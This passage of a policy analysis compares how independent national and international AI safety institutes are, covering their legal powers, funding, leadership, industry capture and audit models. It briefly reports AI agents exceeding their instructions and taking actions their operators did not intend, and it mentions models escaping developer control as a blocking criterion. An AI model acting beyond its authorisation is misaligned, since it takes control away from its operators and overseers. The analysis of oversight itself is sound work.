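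The institute's budget is about $80 million a year, based on an ABC News comparison with its American counterpart. Ministers set the budget as part of a department's spending, and Parliament votes on the department's total.

The institute cannot demand a model from a developer. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that relying on voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company and the public testers disagree about safety. The committee listed ten gaps in British AI law, including the lack of statutory access, of independent checks on companies' safety claims, and of any power to stop a release.

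The disagreement the committee had in mind may already have happened. In a House of Lords exchange in June 2026, printed in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, before their launch, and that Anthropic had launched them anyway. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both. A weakness is not always a reason to stop a release, since the developer may fix it first, but the institute had no power to require a fix.

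The government's position on legislation has moved back and forth. In March 2025 a junior minister, Clark, told MPs that the government was "clear in its ambition" to legislate on the most powerful systems (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). Four months later, when an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers, Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). By September 2026, after a summer in which several AI agents had exceeded their instructions, the AI minister was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", according to a letter to the committee's chair (Narayan, 2026).

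The campaign group ControlAI says the government had already promised to put the institute on a statutory footing. It wants the institute to become an independent regulator under the science ministry. That would solve the problem of access, but a regulator under a ministry would need protections for its director and budget that the present institute lacks.

### What the British institute may say in public

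The institute publishes regularly, including findings that are unwelcome to some. In May 2026 it reported that the length of the cyber tasks AI models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The minister told Parliament about this finding in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), and added that the institute had reported an incident of its own, in which an AI agent took consequential actions its operators had not intended. The institute deserves some credit for disclosing it.

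On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by the institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). The letter warns that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham called for an international agreement on human control of AI the same day. The letter was probably unwelcome to AI companies, but it supported the prime minister's case. A letter that undermined his policy would have been a better test of whether the institute can publish what it likes.

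Parliament has found the institute harder to reach. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to the institute's director in September that a meeting requested in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute then offered a date that fell in a parliamentary recess. It gave evidence in October on a panel with senior government officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

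The delay may have had an innocent cause, such as a full schedule during a summer with many incidents. The Osmotherly Rules are a more lasting problem. Under this guidance, civil servants who appear before a parliamentary committee speak on behalf of their ministers and under their directions. A director who thought a minister had misused a test result would have no independent right to tell MPs so.

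### The British renaming of February 2025

The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then science secretary, announced the change at a security conference in Munich. Ten days later, he wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name "better reflects" the institute's existing focus on serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025).

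But the remit did change. The UK government's founding paper had made societal impacts one of four priorities for testing. Those impacts included biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy harms and effects on democracy. Kyle wrote that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which his own department was addressing by other means. He also "instructed" it to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from, and set up a team on criminal misuse to work with the interior ministry.

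In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute saw a turn towards defence and national security at the UK institute. It cited the partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory and warned that advanced models have security weaknesses of their own. The UK institute's founding paper had already committed it to testing for dangers such as weapons acquisition, so this was more a change of emphasis than a new direction.

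Much of the institute's work stayed the same. It continued to test models before release and to study how humans might lose control of AI, a risk to which Kyle devoted a full paragraph of his letter. Some of its work on society also continued. In 2025 its researchers helped run a large study of how far chatbots can shift people's political opinions.

Kyle removed one of the institute's founding priorities with a speech and a letter. The instruction to test models from everywhere was sensible, and the institute may have wanted it. But under the standard the accreditation committee applied to Iraq, a minister's power to give instructions matters more than their content.

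Kyle had assured MPs that his department would deal with the work on bias, but 17 months later the department ceased to exist. The work may well continue elsewhere in Whitehall, but it is no longer part of the institute's job. Even before 2025, a committee chair had complained at a UK Parliament hearing about "continual name changes". Each new name gave ministers a chance to redefine the body's purpose.

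### The United States: a centre without a permanent head

The American centre, now CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The department created it by administrative decision. Congress funds it but has given it no power to require developers to hand over a model.

CAISI, the US AI safety agency, has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and dismissed him within days. *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s’en va* (24matins, 2026) names him as Collin Burns. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). Fall gave no public reason. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). He was still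 doing both jobs in November.

These departures show how little protection the post offers, but they are not evidence of retaliation, since we do not know that either man left over a finding. The centre also has no leader whose only job is to defend it, and it needs one now. In August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. In a report carried by ABC News, the Associated Press said the White House did not answer its specific questions about the centre. The account of staff reporting informally to a White House office comes from two anonymous former officials, so it is weaker evidence than the absence of published reports, which anyone can check.

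The centre has much less power than the rest of the US government. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to make Anthropic disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. The suspension lasted 18 days, and officials imposed and lifted it at their own discretion, according to *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). In October the president's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, The Straits Times reported. The government can therefore act forcefully on AI safety without basing its decision on a public test result.

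The same is true of decisions about foreign testers. In September, the White House asked developers to keep new models from the British institute. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes its explanation as "because they're American companies", which concerns ownership rather than safety.

### The American renaming of June 2025

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI became the industry's main government contact for testing. Its other tasks were to assess foreign AI systems, look for hidden backdoors in them, and help protect American technology from burdensome regulation abroad.

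As in Britain, the core technical work continued. The centre stayed at NIST, kept its voluntary agreements with developers, and went on testing for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It also continued to publish, reporting in September 2025 that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, lagged behind American ones in performance and security. That finding may have been sound, but the administration was also happy to announce it.

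The first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, before the renaming, so it did not cause her departure. The renaming alone also cannot explain the later silence, because the centre published under its new name for months. The more serious change is that the centre must now resist foreign regulation of American companies, which gives it a reason to avoid findings that would support such regulation. Unlike the British renaming, which removed subjects from the institute's work, the American one gave the centre a second purpose that conflicts with its first.

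In 2026 the centre's name changed again, to include the president's preferred term, "super intelligence". Both changes were quick and needed no vote in Congress.

### Can Congress protect a director from the president?

In many countries, a statute could solve the problem of dismissals. This is harder in the United States, because the Constitution vests executive power in the president, and the Supreme Court has inferred from this that the president has broad power to remove officials.

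The main exception dates from *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), in which the Court held that Congress could protect the Federal Trade Commission's several commissioners from dismissal without cause. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Court refused to extend this protection to an agency with a single director. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), it applied the same rule to another agency with a single director and held that the rule does not depend on the breadth of an agency's authority.

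The Trump administration then asked the Court to overrule *Humphrey's Executor* in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the dismissal of a trade commissioner that the justices heard in December 2025. Any plan for an AI commission with several members has to take the ruling in that case into account. An independent agency with one director could not rely on the 1935 exception anyway, because *Seila Law* had already held that it did not cover such agencies.

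Congress may still be able to protect some officials from removal. The Supreme Court has allowed it to limit the removal of some lower-ranking officials with narrow duties, as in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), which concerned a special prosecutor. The director of a small testing unit inside NIST might qualify if the unit made no policy. But *Seila Law* described this exception narrowly, and the president could still fire the official's superiors.

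Congress could instead put the institute in the legislative branch. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has a head whom the president appoints to a 15-year term but only Congress can remove. This arrangement would limit the institute's powers, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. The institute could test models and publish reports, but it probably could not order a developer to hand over a model or delay a release.

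The more power an American institute has to compel access, therefore, the harder it is to shield its director from presidential control. The record of human rights institutions suggests that an independent adviser is worth having, but if an AI institute can only ask for access, another agency would need the power to require it.

### The EU: strong powers inside the Commission

The European Commission created its AI Office in January 2024. The EU's AI Act, adopted the same year, gives the Office important work but no separate legal existence. The Act defines the Office as a function of the Commission and treats any reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. The Commission appoints one of its own officials to head the Office and can transfer that person to another job. It also pays for the Office from a budget that the European Parliament and the member states' governments approve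 each year.

The European Commission has much stronger powers than the institutes in London or Washington. It can require the developer of a general-purpose AI model to supply documents and to give access to the model through a technical interface or to its source code. It can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can restrict the model or order its withdrawal from the market. Under the AI Act's timetable, from August 2026 a developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply most clearly to models already on the EU market, so they are harder to use on a model that a developer keeps to itself.

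EU treaties forbid the Commission to take instructions from any national government, so officials in its AI Office are well protected against pressure from member states. The treaties do not protect them from the Commission's own leaders, who also want European AI companies to grow and who negotiate with the United States over trade. The AI Office itself promotes the use of AI as well as supervising developers. If a commissioner wanted to postpone a case against an American company during trade talks, the AI Act would give the Office no power to proceed alone. The Commission also decides what to publish, within rules that protect trade secrets.

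The Act does provide one outside check, a scientific panel of independent experts that can send the AI Office a formal alert when it suspects that a model poses a serious risk across the EU. Panel members must be independent of AI developers, may not take instructions from anyone, and must publish declarations of interests. The panel can start an inquiry but not complete it, so the Commission may still take no action.

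### The AI Act's rules for national authorities

National authorities enforce most of the EU AI Act's rules on AI systems, as opposed to general-purpose models. Article 70 requires these authorities to exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". It also requires governments to give them adequate money, staff and technical resources, and to report to the Commission on those resources every two years.

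This duty concerns conduct, and the Act mostly leaves the structure of authorities to national law. It does not set a term of office for an authority's head or list the grounds for dismissal. Italy, for example, gave the main supervisory role in 2025 to its National Cybersecurity Agency. The prime minister appoints the agency's director and can remove them. The agency may behave impartially, but the accreditation committee would want to know what happens if the agency investigates a system that the prime minister's office has bought.

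The Act is stricter when the state is likely to be the user. For many high-risk systems in policing, border control, justice and elections, member states must choose their data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions. EU law requires data protection authorities to act with "complete independence" and allows their members to be dismissed only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job.

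Courts have enforced this standard. In 2012 Hungary replaced its data protection commissioner's office with a new authority and ended the commissioner's term early. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that this broke EU law, because a government that can end a term by reorganising the office can put pressure on whoever holds it. British ministers have abolished the department that housed the AI Security Institute. If they had also abolished a director's post, no court would have had a similar rule to apply.

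The drafters evidently saw that an oversight body needs more protection when it oversees its own government. They did not apply this reasoning to the AI Office, perhaps because it mainly oversees companies. But the Office's decisions affect trade, industrial policy and the Commission's reputation, so its superiors also have a stake in them.

### Five other countries

South Korea opened its AI safety institute in November 2024 inside a state-funded electronics research institute. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the institute a legal basis, which most of its counterparts lack. But the Act allows the science minister to operate such an institute, so it confirms the minister's control instead of limiting it.

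Japan founded its institute in February 2024 within a public agency that promotes information technology, and about a dozen ministries and agencies take part. Having so many sponsors could prevent any one minister from dominating the institute, but it could also make the institute slow to say anything that one of them dislikes. Canada announced its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. It belongs to the industry ministry, which also promotes Canadian AI, but independent researchers receive part of the money through a research organisation.

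*Singapore* gave the role to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. Academic freedom may help keep the centre independent, but the government still funds it, and Norway's experience with its human rights centre shows that a university can decide it has other priorities. *India* announced a network of universities and research institutes in January 2025, coordinated under the technology ministry's national AI programme. A network is difficult to silence by dismissing one person, but its members depend on the ministry for projects, and no one is specifically responsible for objecting if the ministry ignores an awkward subject.

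None of the five institutes can compel a developer to hand over a model. For most of them, the host organization's general rules on staff and publications matter more than any rule written for AI.

### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The 40 experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assess published research for governments rather than test models. The UN General Assembly created the panel by resolution in 2025. Member states appointed the experts from a shortlist drawn up by the UN secretary-general, and the experts serve in a personal capacity for fixed terms. On paper, these rules give them more protection than the heads of most national institutes have.

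The panel's weaknesses concern its funding and its members' interests. Its preliminary report named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which originated in technology wealth. Tucker and colleagues objected that the report gave no amounts or conditions, did not separate money from in-kind help, and included no declarations of members' interests. They stressed that this was not evidence of capture. They also noted that the report used a good deal of evidence from developers, despite warning against relying on developers' assessments of their own systems.

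Four of the 40 experts on the UN's AI panel work mainly for large American technology companies, according to Oweke's *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. They are too few to outvote the rest, and they know things that others don't, but the other members and the public need to know when one of them is discussing an employer's product. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database, and the UN panel could easily do the same.

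Developing countries wanted a limited role in guiding the AI panel, and richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The founding resolution left the working rules open, so the panel's leaders must write and administer them. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, points out that governments collectively decide these rules for the UN's climate panel. Leaving governments out keeps them from negotiating the AI panel's summary line by line, as they do with climate reports. It also means that the panel's leaders draft the conflict-of-interest rule that binds them.

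Oweke reports that member states did not want the UN's digital technology office to run the panel's secretariat. Tucker and colleagues found that the office runs it anyway and has its own policies to promote. They recommended a barrier between the secretariat and the scientific work, pooled funding, and a standing committee on conflicts of interest. One of these critics, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that first proposed the panel, so she was not opposed to the idea.

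### Why governments keep their institutes close

Governments have serious reasons for keeping AI institutes inside ministries, the most obvious being speed. Britain had an institute within months of deciding to create one, while waiting for a bill might have taken years and meant missing a period of very fast progress in AI. Kyle could add a team on criminal misuse by announcing it. The institute also recruited technical specialists quickly, at salaries below those in the private sector, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri regard its staff as its most critical asset. Several other national institutes now use its free testing software, Inspect.

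*Access to secret information* is a harder advantage to replace. Kyle's letter mentions work with the defence ministry's laboratory, the interior ministry and the National Cyber Security Centre. To judge whether a model would help a real attacker, testers need to know what real attackers can do. Officials share this information more readily with colleagues they have vetted and whose minister they know.

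Ministers also claim that closeness brings influence. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* quotes a minister in the House of Lords calling the institute's research "advice the Government listen to and take very seriously". According to Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, the institute's role is to build up evidence on AI risks to inform government decisions. An outside body might publish better reports, but ministers might not read them. Narayan has described Britain's access to models before their release as "really, really unique", in ITPro's *Reports*. He told Parliament in July that the institute had received such access to recent leading models, although legislation might eventually be needed, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Companies may well give more access to a body whose government they want to please.

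The argument from speed justifies starting an institute without a statute, but it has weakened every year since 2023 and does not explain why the institute still lacks one three years later. The institute already has staff, methods and a reputation, and Parliament could now give it legal protection without interrupting its work.

People outside a minister's own staff can also handle classified work. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees how the intelligence agencies use surveillance and sees some of the most sensitive material the state holds. An Act of Parliament gives the commissioner a fixed term, and in most circumstances ministers cannot remove the commissioner without a vote of both Houses. The arrangements for an AI institute would be more complicated, because it needs a much larger staff and a closer working relationship with the agencies.

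The argument that closeness to government brings influence is the best of the three, because human rights institutions do suffer when ministers ignore them. But governments find it easiest to follow advice that suits them, and the public cannot tell from a minister's praise what happened to the rest. Britain's institute could keep its daily contact with officials and still have the right to publish, a protected director and ministers who are required to reply. It would then lose some goodwill when it embarrassed a minister. The American centre has moved closer to the White House and stopped publishing, and there is so far no public sign that this closeness has given it influence.

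### The bodies compared

The columns on law, leaders, money and staff follow the standards for human rights institutions, and an added column covers access to AI. The entries for the five smaller national institutes describe how their governments set them up.

| Body | Legal basis | Protection of the head | Money | Who employs the staff | Power to demand access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministers' decision | No statutory term | Department's budget, about $80 million a year | Civil service | None |
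| US centre (CAISSI) | Commerce Department's decision | None, and only an acting head | Congress, $10 million a year | Commerce Department | None |
| EU AI Office | Commission decision, with powers in the AI Act | No protected term | Commission's budget | Commission | Yes, backed by fines |
| National authorities under the AI Act | National law | Varies, strong for data protection authorities | National budgets, which must be adequate | National agencies | Yes, for AI systems they supervise |
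| South Korea | AI Basic Act | No protected term | State, through the host | Public research institute | None |
| Japan | Government decision | No statutory term | State, through the host | Public technology agency | None |
| Canada | Government decision | No statutory term | C$50 million over five years | Industry ministry and research partners | None |
| Singapore | Government designation | University's own rules | Government research funds | University | None |
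| India | Ministry programme | No statutory term | National AI programme | Mostly universities and research institutes | None |
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly resolution | Fixed terms for all members | Three governments and a private fund named, amounts undisclosed | Members keep their outside jobs | None |

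## What do the human rights records leave out about capture by companies?

The Paris Principles were written to protect human rights institutions from governments, because governments sign the human rights treaties and are usually the ones accused of breaking them. The accreditation committee therefore asks whether ministers control an institution's appointments, money or staff. None of the disputes over India, Egypt, Iraq or Hungary was about pressure from a company. The absence of such disputes doesn't show that human rights commissions are good at resisting companies, since few have had to depend on one. A commission investigating a mine, for example, does not need to recruit its investigators from the mining industry.

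An AI institute has to ask a handful of companies for the models it tests, and it competes with them for specialists. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), call a regulator captured only if the industry acted to influence it and its decisions repeatedly moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's. Almost all the public evidence about AI institutes falls short of this demanding test, because it shows that companies have opportunities to influence their overseers but rarely that they have succeeded.

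### Access, staff and computing

A company that gives an institute access voluntarily can stop giving it. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on government access to AI models before release, but Quartz (2026) reported that it left the access voluntary. A company can also limit testing without refusing access, by sending the model three days before launch instead of three weeks, or by withholding the version without safeguards. Testers need that version to find out what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards.

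The best evidence is from September 2026, when Anthropic declined to submit new models to the British institute. It did so after a request from the White House. The episode shows that access can end quickly, but not that a company has ended it to punish an unwelcome finding.

*Staff* move in both directions. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025, after her institute had tested Anthropic's models. Jade Leung worked at OpenAI before joining the British institute, where she is now vice-chair. Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025, on condition that he not lobby the government for them until two years after he left office.

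There is no sign that any of the three did a company a favour while in public office. But a tester who hopes to work for a developer next year, at several times the salary, has a reason to word findings gently before leaving, and colleagues would find it hard to tell this from ordinary caution.

Institutes also rely on companies for computing and data. In July 2025 the British institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control. Its backers included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, which offered computing. Amazon develops its own models and is a large investor in Anthropic. The fund pays outside researchers and does not pay for tests of either company's models, so it is weak evidence that companies influence testing. But it shows that even an institute with one of the largest budgets of its kind found company support useful.

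Dependence on data is harder to avoid, because only the developer knows how many customers have tried to get the model's help with a crime. An institute that offends the developer may still get the model but lose access to these records.

### Knowing less than the company

Even an institute with full access has to decide where to look, and the developer's engineers know much more about the model than the testers do. When a test gives a worrying result, the engineers can argue that it is an artefact of the test. They will often be right, but an institute without its own experts cannot tell when they are wrong. Over time, its staff may come to define the risks as the industry does. This kind of influence leaves almost no record, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence of how common it is.

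The shortage of outside expertise is better documented. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals for governments, that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". Illinois has passed a law that requires audits of AI developers. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) presents the objection that nobody yet practises the profession the law describes.

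### Lobbying over the overseer's own law

Companies can also try to shape the law that creates the overseer. OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June 2026. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security + Technology, Khan (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders that week, and that the blueprint's evaluator could not block a release. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic published a framework that would let the government block releases.

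AI companies do not always want the same rules. When Massachusetts considered an AI safety bill, Anthropic supported it, while OpenAI objected to its wording and recommended a requirement like the one in Illinois, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Such disagreements make capture harder, because legislators can ask each company what is wrong with the other's proposal. The disagreements help less when all the companies would benefit from the same weakness in the rules, such as a right to choose their own evaluators.

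Lobbying of this kind is legal and often useful, because legislators need to know what a test involves. The clearest recent example is a draft bill that Anthropic circulated confidentially in Congress and Politico published on 16 October 2026.

### The Anthropic bill

Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models for catastrophic risks. Developers could pay their evaluators, but the payment could not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to alert the department. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them.

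The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026) adds, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including the new Illinois law.

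Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, objected that auditors without licences would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft directed the court to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model on the market. Both compared the draft with stricter existing or proposed law. Hashim, too, preferred the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July and which does set requirements for evaluators.

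The company at first defended the draft as "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, gave a fuller reply, much of which Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted, and that the damage thresholds came from Californian law. He said the company would rewrite the clause on state laws, partly to leave states a role in setting standards for evaluators. He argued that the power to block models was substantial enough to need a guard against abuse, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever used it.

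Mowshowitz, a writer on AI and a critic of the bill, answered that an evaluator "picked by the lab" would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. This is the most important objection, because the court would hear evidence from a department that got most of its information from someone the defendant had hired.

Anthropic had itself warned of this danger four months earlier, in its June framework, which used the term "evaluator shopping" for companies seeking out the least demanding evaluator. It suggested that the government explore licensing evaluators, rate them, and assign the best ones to developers at random in high-stakes cases. It also suggested paying evaluators from a common fund and making them wait before taking jobs in the industry. Some of these were only options, and a company may reasonably ask Congress for less than its ideal. But the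 draft would have overridden state laws while leaving out the main protections against evaluator shopping.

Anthropic also had a legitimate reason to want a court involved. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) recounts that in June the Commerce Department had required the company to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, and Hashim describes the draft as the work of a company targeted by a "capricious executive branch". That explains the court test better than it explains self-certified evaluators, although a hostile department could also abuse a licensing system by licensing only evaluators it could control.

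The draft is good evidence that a company tried to write favourable terms for its own overseer, but it does not show capture, because Congress has not adopted it and publicity forced the company to promise changes within days. Anthropic's influence also has limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly told Congress how to regulate AI, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception of his proposals outside the company as chilly.

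### Illinois: the developer hires its auditor

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of AI developers. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, quotes Governor JB Pritzker as saying that Congress and the president had not passed a similar law because many of them were "captive to special interests". The Illinois law is also vulnerable to capture, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

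The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, each must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie any part of the payment to the result. The auditor must disclose its staff's conflicts of interest. The developer must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, so the auditor has a legal right of access, which the British and American institutes lack.

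However, if the developer finds an auditor too critical, it can hire a different one the following year. The ban on payment by results does not prevent this, because the auditor still earns its full fee for the critical report and loses only the next contract. The Act also does not limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one developer, or stop an auditor's staff from going to work for the company they have just examined.

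The developer also controls much of what others learn. It may forbid the auditor to take notes or remove documents, for reasons such as protecting trade secrets. It redacts the report before publishing it or sending the state a copy, though it must explain the redactions. The Act mentions unredacted reports held by the state but does not give the state a clear right to demand one.

The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, including the safety framework that the developer wrote for itself. That framework defines the level of capability at which a model becomes dangerous, so a developer that sets the level too high could receive a favourable audit every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives the maximum fine for a first violation as $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the audit rule covers.

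| Question | Anthropic's June framework | Anthropic's October draft | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator or auditor? | Developer, with random assignment as an option | Developer | Developer |
| Who pays? | Developer, a common fund or the government | Developer may pay | Developer |
| What qualifies someone for the work? | Independence and competence, with licensing as an option | Registration and self-certification | Demonstrated competence |
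| Who can block a dangerous model? | A government agency, possibly only through a court | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Nobody, under this law |

Illinois could fix the main fault fairly easily. The Act already charges large developers a share of the state's administrative costs. The state could add the cost of the audits to that charge and choose the auditors itself.

### Boeing: inspectors on the company's payroll

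Amodei has suggested aviation as a model for AI. According to Coin Insider, he wrote in a June essay that advanced models, "like airplanes", should have to pass technical tests before release. Aviation also has one of the best-documented cases of an overseer depending too much on a company.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has long delegated some of its checks to manufacturers because it cannot employ enough specialists to do them all. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, it selected, paid and managed the employees who did these checks for the FAA. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

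The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and important FAA staff did not know about the change. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and called the result catastrophic. In 2020 a House of Representatives committee found that some of the employees representing the FAA had known of this test and had not reported it.

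The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the representatives who replied had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty sensor reading triggered the software on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing later admitted in a settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided how much training airline pilots needed.

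The FAA had a statute, a large budget and the power to ground the aircraft, yet it missed the danger. Legal powers are therefore not enough if the overseer relies on the company to tell it what is new or risky. An AI institute can use outside evaluators for routine tests, but its own employees should examine any capability that is new or could cause a disaster.

The change to the software during development matters for AI too, since developers often alter a model or give it new tools after testers have seen it. The law should require developers to report such changes, and the institute should repeat its most important tests on the version customers use.

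The parallel is weaker in other respects. Illinois auditors will not work for the developer, so the developer's managers cannot block their promotion. An aircraft crash also leaves wreckage and a flight recorder, while investigators may never establish that an AI system contributed to a fraud or a cyberattack, so mistakes by AI evaluators could stay hidden for longer.

Congress reformed the system in December 2020 but kept delegation. It gave the FAA a say in which company employees could represent it and prohibited companies from interfering with them. If the FAA still needs manufacturers' experts after a century of commercial aviation, an AI institute will also need experts from AI companies, but it should at least decide who they are.

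### The conflict between the two protections

China, the European Union and many other governments grounded the 737 MAX before the United States did. On 12 March 2019, two days after the second crash, Boeing's chief executive called President Trump to defend the aircraft's safety. The call did not prevent the grounding, which Trump announced the next day, but few companies under investigation can speak directly to the president. A company that a government regards as a national champion can ask ministers to restrain an overseer, and ministers will sometimes agree.

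Keeping ministers away from the institute, as the Paris Principles recommend, protects it but also weakens its position against a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Ministers can offer contracts, threaten legislation or raise a refusal with a foreign government, none of which an institute can do alone. An independent institute with no legal powers can publish a complaint if a developer ignores its request, but the developer can ignore the complaint as well.

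Closeness between ministers and testers works only while both want the same thing. Under the Anthropic draft, only the Commerce Department, which also promotes American technology, could ask a court to block a model. It could therefore protect a favoured company by not going to court. Stanciuc reports that the draft barred every other agency and official from suspending a model, although Cimino said that export controls and national security powers would remain. Anthropic wanted these limits as a defence against a hostile government, but they would also have protected a company that the government favoured.

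A government can also use its power against a company it dislikes. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in March 2026 in its dispute with the Defense Department, which had designated the company a supply chain risk. The injunction does not settle the case. A testing body under the same president could face pressure to find faults in that company's models and overlook them in a rival's.

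Companies have their own reason to want an overseer that ministers do not control. A developer that fears political punishment will resist giving the government strong inspection powers, with some justification. It has a weaker case for refusing those powers to an institute that must treat all developers alike.

Much of the conflict disappears if the government gives its support in advance and in general terms. A parliament can pass a law that obliges every large developer to cooperate with the institute. The institute can then rely on the state's power without needing a minister's help in each case, so a minister cannot trade that help for a less critical report.

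### Safeguards against both

The law should let the institute demand any model from a developer above a certain size and ask a judge to enforce the demand. Ministers should not be able to start, stop or delay a test. The institute should run the same basic tests on every model that meets published criteria, and give written reasons when it runs more or fewer. That would protect a disfavoured company from harassment and prevent a national champion from getting an exemption.

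Such a law has less force against foreign developers. A British court could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not easily obtain an unreleased model from a server in California, and could not overrule an American export order. In those cases the institute would still need its government to negotiate an agreement, which should cover all the country's developers and run for several years.

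If the institute uses outside evaluators, it should license them and assign them to developers at random, for perhaps three years at a time. Developers would pay into a common fund and could object to an evaluator only over a conflict of interest. An evaluator could then write a harsh report without losing next year's work. The institute should run the licensing system, rather than a ministry, so that ministers could not use it to exclude evaluators they disliked.

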